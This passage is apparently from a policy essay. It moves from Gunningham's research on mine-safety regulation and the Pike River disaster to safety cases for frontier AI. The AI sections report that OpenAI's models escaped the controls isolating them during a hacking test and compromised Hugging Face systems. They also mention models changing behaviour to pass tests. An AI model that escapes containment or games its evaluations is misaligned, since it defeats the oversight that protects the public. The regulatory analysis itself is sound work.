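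Many managers thought it unfair to prosecute people who had been careful, and they became guarded. One inspector said that managers refused to talk without a lawyer present 10 to 20 percent of the time. A mining company complained that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach the rest of the industry, because nobody involved would speak while a prosecution was under way. Many inspectors also stopped giving practical advice, because a company might later use it as a defence in court.

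The paper gives good evidence that trust collapsed, but much weaker evidence that safety suffered. It found no credible statistics on the effect, since deaths were too few to compare from year to year and injury figures were unreliable. Managers who feared prosecution also had an interest in saying that prosecutions harmed safety. Unions and some academics thought the industry was overreacting. Still, most of the inspectors interviewed agreed that the breakdown of trust was harming safety, and they had less reason to exaggerate.

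Gunningham (2007) reviewed the evidence on deterrence in *Prosecution for OHS Offences* and found little support for a policy of almost never prosecuting, because it gives regulators no credible way to deal with companies that refuse to comply. Prosecution seems to work best against small firms and against those that deliberately break the law for profit. Companies that think they are behaving well may resent being prosecuted and stop cooperating.

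Gunningham proposed that the decision to prosecute should depend on the seriousness of the risk, the company's record and how blameworthy it was, whether or not anyone got hurt. A mining company that ignored repeated gas warnings could then be prosecuted before an explosion, and a careful manager would not be prosecuted merely because someone had died. The law already allowed this, since the offence was exposing workers to danger, but the authorities rarely prosecuted unless someone had been injured.

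Some inspectors were already working in roughly this way. They started with advice, warned mines when considering a serious breach, and issued orders if managers would not act. Mines that dealt with them reported high trust. But the unions wanted more prosecutions, and employers were campaigning to weaken the law, so a middle course needed political support that the inspectorate could not create by itself.

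### Pike River

On 19 November 2010 an explosion at the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand killed 29 men. The royal commission into the disaster found that the company had pushed for production before the mine was ready, and that its directors and executives had paid too little attention to safety, as World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reported. RNZ (2012) reported particularly heavy criticism of the regulator, the Department of Labour, for failing to supervise the mine properly.

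The department had already commissioned Gunningham and David Neal, a barrister, to review its dealings with the company. They finished in July 2011 and found that mining inspectors had not carried out general audits of safety systems, that they had too little training and written guidance, and that the inspectors' managers lacked mining expertise.

Even so, Gunningham and Neal concluded that the department had devoted reasonable resources to mine inspection, given the industry's small size, its injury statistics and the expected level of risk. They also considered the inspectors' workload reasonable. They thought the inspectors' approach at Pike River was appropriate because the company seemed cooperative and responded to informal recommendations. They described safety culture as "largely intangible" and not easy to investigate.

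The Pike River Royal Commission stated that the evidence before it did not support these conclusions. It found that the department had been an ineffective regulator of underground coal mining. New Zealand had only two mining inspectors at the time. In February 2010 a group within the department had warned its managers that the potential for catastrophe was "very real" and that it had no realistic way to inspect every high-hazard site. The managers refused to hire a third inspector.

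Nobody with coal mining expertise had reviewed the inspectors' work before the explosion. One inspector testified that managers had sometimes praised him for following the modern approach of working with voluntary compliance. The department judged its performance partly by how quickly it completed investigations and answered emails, which were poor measures of mine safety.

The commission's view is more convincing. Injury statistics are a poor measure of the risk of a rare explosion, as the commission pointed out. A company can also be polite to inspectors and accept their suggestions while its safety system is failing, and the inspectors could not tell this without a systems audit. Gunningham had argued that self-regulation needs close public scrutiny, so it is odd that the review gave so much weight to the company's apparent cooperation. However, he and Neal finished more than a year before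 the commission reported, and the commission probably had much more evidence.

International Coal News' *Pike River report finds no one accountable* describes a later inquiry by David Shanks, a public servant, and Jane Meares, a lawyer. The inquiry found systemic failures at the department and at the ministry that had granted the mining permits, but did not find any individual employee at fault.

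In an article for the NZ Herald, Gunningham blamed the disaster on poor risk management. He drew on more than 60 interviews in the Australian coal industry. One interviewee compared risk assessment to torturing a spy, because if you do it for long enough you get the answer you want. Gunningham still opposed a return to detailed rules, and instead wanted better training, stronger leadership and, above all, more trust between the industry, its workers and the regulator.

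Gunningham (2015), in *Lessons from Pike River*, put more emphasis on the regulator. He argued that safety depends on well-designed regulation, effective enforcement, a competent and motivated operator, and genuine participation by workers. He considered a skilled regulator with adequate resources essential, and thought even good legislation would probably fail without one. His view fits the commission's findings much better than the 2011 review's conclusion that the department's resources were reasonable. He also warned that free-market ideology could weaken all these protections and lead to another disaster.

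New Zealand responded to the Pike River disaster by creating a new regulator, WorkSafe, and passing a new safety law in 2015. In a briefing for the disaster's 15th anniversary, the public health group PHCC called for stronger enforcement and higher fines. The responsible minister was proposing at the time to shift WorkSafe's focus away from enforcement.

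## Safety cases for frontier AI, tested against Gunningham's conditions

### The 2024 proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, should write safety cases much as oil and nuclear companies do. The developer would write the case before a major decision, such as releasing a model. A separate team or an outside body would review it, and then the company's leaders or a regulator would decide.

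A safety case in their scheme has four parts, which they sketch for an imaginary model. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. This model is open to anyone with a free online account, and its safety case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt it and build tools around it, after which the developer must write a new case. The objective defines "safe enough", here a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims. The evidence for those claims comes from capability tests, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

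The sketch uses what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause a catastrophe, even if it tried. They expected early safety cases to rely on this argument, but expected it to stop working as models improved. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards will hold, that the model reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified that the model will not cause serious harm. In 2024 no well-established method could support any of these three arguments.

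For hacking, at least one developer has already reached that point. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during an internal test of their hacking ability, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case for testing such models has to depend largely on containment, which failed in this test.

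Buhl and colleagues list six industry conditions that favour safety cases over fixed rules:

1. Experts don't know which precise rules would make the activity safe.
2. Rules are slow to change once they exist.
3. Developers know much more than regulators.
4. The activity is very risky.
5. Few developers are covered.
6. Those developers can afford the cost.

They think most of these hold for frontier AI, but they call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about it.

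The first three conditions are close to Gunningham's argument about railways, and the last two match his view that large operators can bear more demanding regulation than small ones. The list leaves out the regulator's ability. Buhl and colleagues explain in a footnote that this doesn't clearly favour either rules or safety cases, since writing rules and judging safety cases both take skill. That comparison is fair, but Gunningham thought that even good legislation would probably fail without a skilled regulator. Buhl and colleagues come close to this view later in the paper, when they call effective review one of the most important factors in using safety cases well.

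### How the ideas reached AI policy

Buhl and colleagues don't cite Gunningham, whose main work on safety regulation came out well before anyone proposed safety cases for frontier AI. They do cite two chapters that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese co-wrote, one on meta-regulation and one on management-based regulation. They also cite Hopkins, Gunningham's colleague at ANU, when they say that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries and that safety cases go wrong without a capable reviewer.

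The link to Gunningham is therefore a set of shared ideas. His conditions are still a useful test because he developed them for industries that share AI's basic problem, which is that companies know more than their regulators.

### What a 1-in-10-million limit would take to check

Nobody could check the limit in the sketch by waiting. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent system-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10 million, a reviewer would need about 3 ÷ 0.0000001, or 30 million, system-years without a catastrophe. With a hundred different models, this would take 300,000 years. Running more copies of the same model would help much less, because copies share the same flaws.

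If ten models ran for five years without a catastrophe, that record would rule out only yearly risks above about 6%, which is more than half a million times the limit.

A reviewer therefore has to judge the argument. Suppose a developer expects one serious attempt a year to use its model for a mass-casualty attack, and has three safeguards that each miss 1 attempt in 250. If the safeguards fail independently, an attack gets through about once in 16 million years, which meets the limit. The developer could support each failure rate with about 750 tests without a miss. But if a single trick defeats all three safeguards, the risk could be as high as 1 in 250 a year, and testing each safeguard separately might never reveal this. A competent reviewer would spend most of their time checking whether the safeguards are independent.

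Buhl and colleagues offer the limit only as an illustration. They expect early safety cases to use broader objectives, such as showing that a model does not cross certain capability thresholds.

### The critique from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the engineering method behind it. They object mainly that AI safety cases tend to justify a model after it is finished. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in testing.

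They want developers to start before training and record what they did about each hazard. For example, a model may learn about chemical weapons from its training data. The developer could train it to refuse dangerous requests, add another safeguard because that training is imperfect, and state what risk remains and who has accepted it. Without this work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms what the company had already decided. This is much the same as the ritualism that Gunningham and Sinclair found in mines.

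The criticism is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document and tell developers to start it during design. It applies better to later work that focuses on the decision to release a model. Feakins and colleagues also criticise one paper for implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest that more capable systems need safer organisations around them. Gunningham's research supports this suggestion, since mines with identical safety standards got very different results.

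Their treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They point out that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite. They suggest that the ALARP principle eases this problem, but if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost of preventing it is grossly disproportionate. Buhl and colleagues describe a more workable scheme from other industries, which sets a ceiling on risk and applies ALARP only below it.

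### From releasing models to training them

The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, so a safety case written only for public release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

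*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. OpenAI documents how it trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

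The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Buhl and colleagues mention, which a third party writes against the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them, and because they were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither point is a strong reason to reject a dissent report that accompanies a safety case. People who have spent months on a model will tend to look for evidence that it is safe, so someone should be assigned to look for evidence that it is unsafe.

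### Who can refuse?

Gunningham wanted large rail operators to make their case before they could operate, with a regulator able to turn them down. Buhl and colleagues include that arrangement among their options, but also allow a weaker one in which developers would have to submit safety cases and the regulator would have no power to penalise them or restrict deployment.

They argue that regulators would learn how the leading developers manage risk, which would help in writing rules for less advanced systems. Regulators would also get practice in reviewing safety cases, and could take on stronger powers if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks.

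This makes sense as a training period. Victoria's regulator also used pilot assessments to prepare for its work on chemical sites, but the companies there knew they would need a licence within two years. An open-ended trial is riskier, because a disaster may be the first clear evidence that a regulator needs stronger powers.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could use a safety case after an incident to judge whether a developer had been negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes documentation that would make liability easier to establish, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and other fields. Liability could supply some of the intermediate penalties that Gunningham found missing in rail regulation. However, courts usually act after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

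At OpenAI, the company's own executives have the power to refuse. They have been willing to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, which is self-regulation in Gunningham's terms.

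### Who should review the case?

Buhl and colleagues want outside organisations to help with safety cases. These organisations could supply evidence, repeat a test for the reviewer or review the whole case. This would help make up for reviewers' lack of time, expertise and independence from the developer. Buhl and colleagues treat outside help as a goal for a mature system and would not delay safety cases until it is available.

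Gunningham preferred the regulator to review safety cases itself, because he thought third-party audits had well-documented flaws. Part of the disagreement arises because Australia already had rail regulators who could learn to judge safety cases, while much of the expertise in frontier AI is inside the companies. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, identify a related problem in nuclear power, where nobody has properly documented who understands both reactors and AI. They want independent regulators to develop expertise in both, partly to avoid regulatory capture.

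Direct government review is more realistic than it may seem because there are so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a policy framework that relies on private assessors, argues that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Suppose each developer submitted four safety cases a year, and each took 800 hours to assess, as the safety case for a large chemical site in Victoria could. That would occupy about ten full-time assessors. Even if AI cases took ten times as long, a government could afford the staff. Hiring them would be harder, because the developers want the same people.

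A private assessor also depends on the company for access. OpenAI invited Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, to send six evaluators for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, Apollo's only recourse was to complain publicly, whereas a regulator could have legal powers to demand access.

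### Fixed rules

Gunningham wanted a few prescriptive rules alongside the safety case, and Buhl and colleagues broadly agree. They suggest that regulators could require particular safeguards, write specific rules for well-understood risks, and turn good practice at the frontier into rules for later systems of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system. The two approaches are compatible if the rules set only a minimum and the developer still has to explain why its whole system is safe.

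OpenAI's recent precautions include some good candidates for such rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training runs without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

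An inspector could check the last of these by ordering a stop and timing it, much as Hopkins and Wilkinson wanted mine inspectors to ask to see the water sprays running. This test would not show whether staff would give the order in time, so it could not replace the safety case.

### Staff and daily practice

Gunningham wanted workers involved at every stage because they see hazards that managers and inspectors miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that months before OpenAI's models escaped testing, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. This closely resembles the culture of on-time running that Hopkins found behind the Glenbrook rail accident.

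OpenAI later fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information and argue that they followed the company's norms. They write that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. In the Fortune article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) takes the firings as evidence against self-policing.

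The letter gives one side of a dispute, and it can't show how many employees are afraid. But if the fear is real, it would weaken the safety case directly. A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to write that a training run should not go ahead, just as a job safety card is useful only if a miner can stop work to fill it in. An outside reviewer could test this by privately asking people who wrote dissent reports what they left out. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which would make such conversations easier. Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to keep that promise.

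### What the law requires now

None of the main American or European rules for frontier AI makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept a safety case. California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act require developers to manage severe risks, but neither requires a licence that a regulator can refuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses and reduces these risks to meet its duties under both laws.

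According to Koch, the White House wants AI companies to police themselves. Gunningham rejected that approach for railways.

OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Such institutions would bring AI regulation closer to Gunningham's model if they could also act on a bad result.

### Are AI hazards too poorly understood?

The most serious objection to AI safety cases is that nobody knows the hazards of a frontier model the way an offshore operator knows that gas can leak and explode. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, perhaps fatally, because a system more capable than people may do things that nobody could have expected. If so, a developer could control every hazard in its safety case and still miss the most important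 one. Testing may not reveal it, because a model might change its behaviour to pass, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge.

They reply that if a developer can't make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced model, it should not deploy the model. The developer could also apply for a narrower use that is easier to defend than a general release. This is a good reply, because ignorance about a model's dangers is a reason to withhold it, not to stop requiring evidence that it is safe. MIRI's own proposal is to estimate the total risk and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its benefits, but that estimate would have to account for the same unknown hazards.

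But the reply works only if a reviewer can recognise an inadequate case and someone is willing and able to stop a release. For now, that decision is mostly up to the company that wants to release the model.
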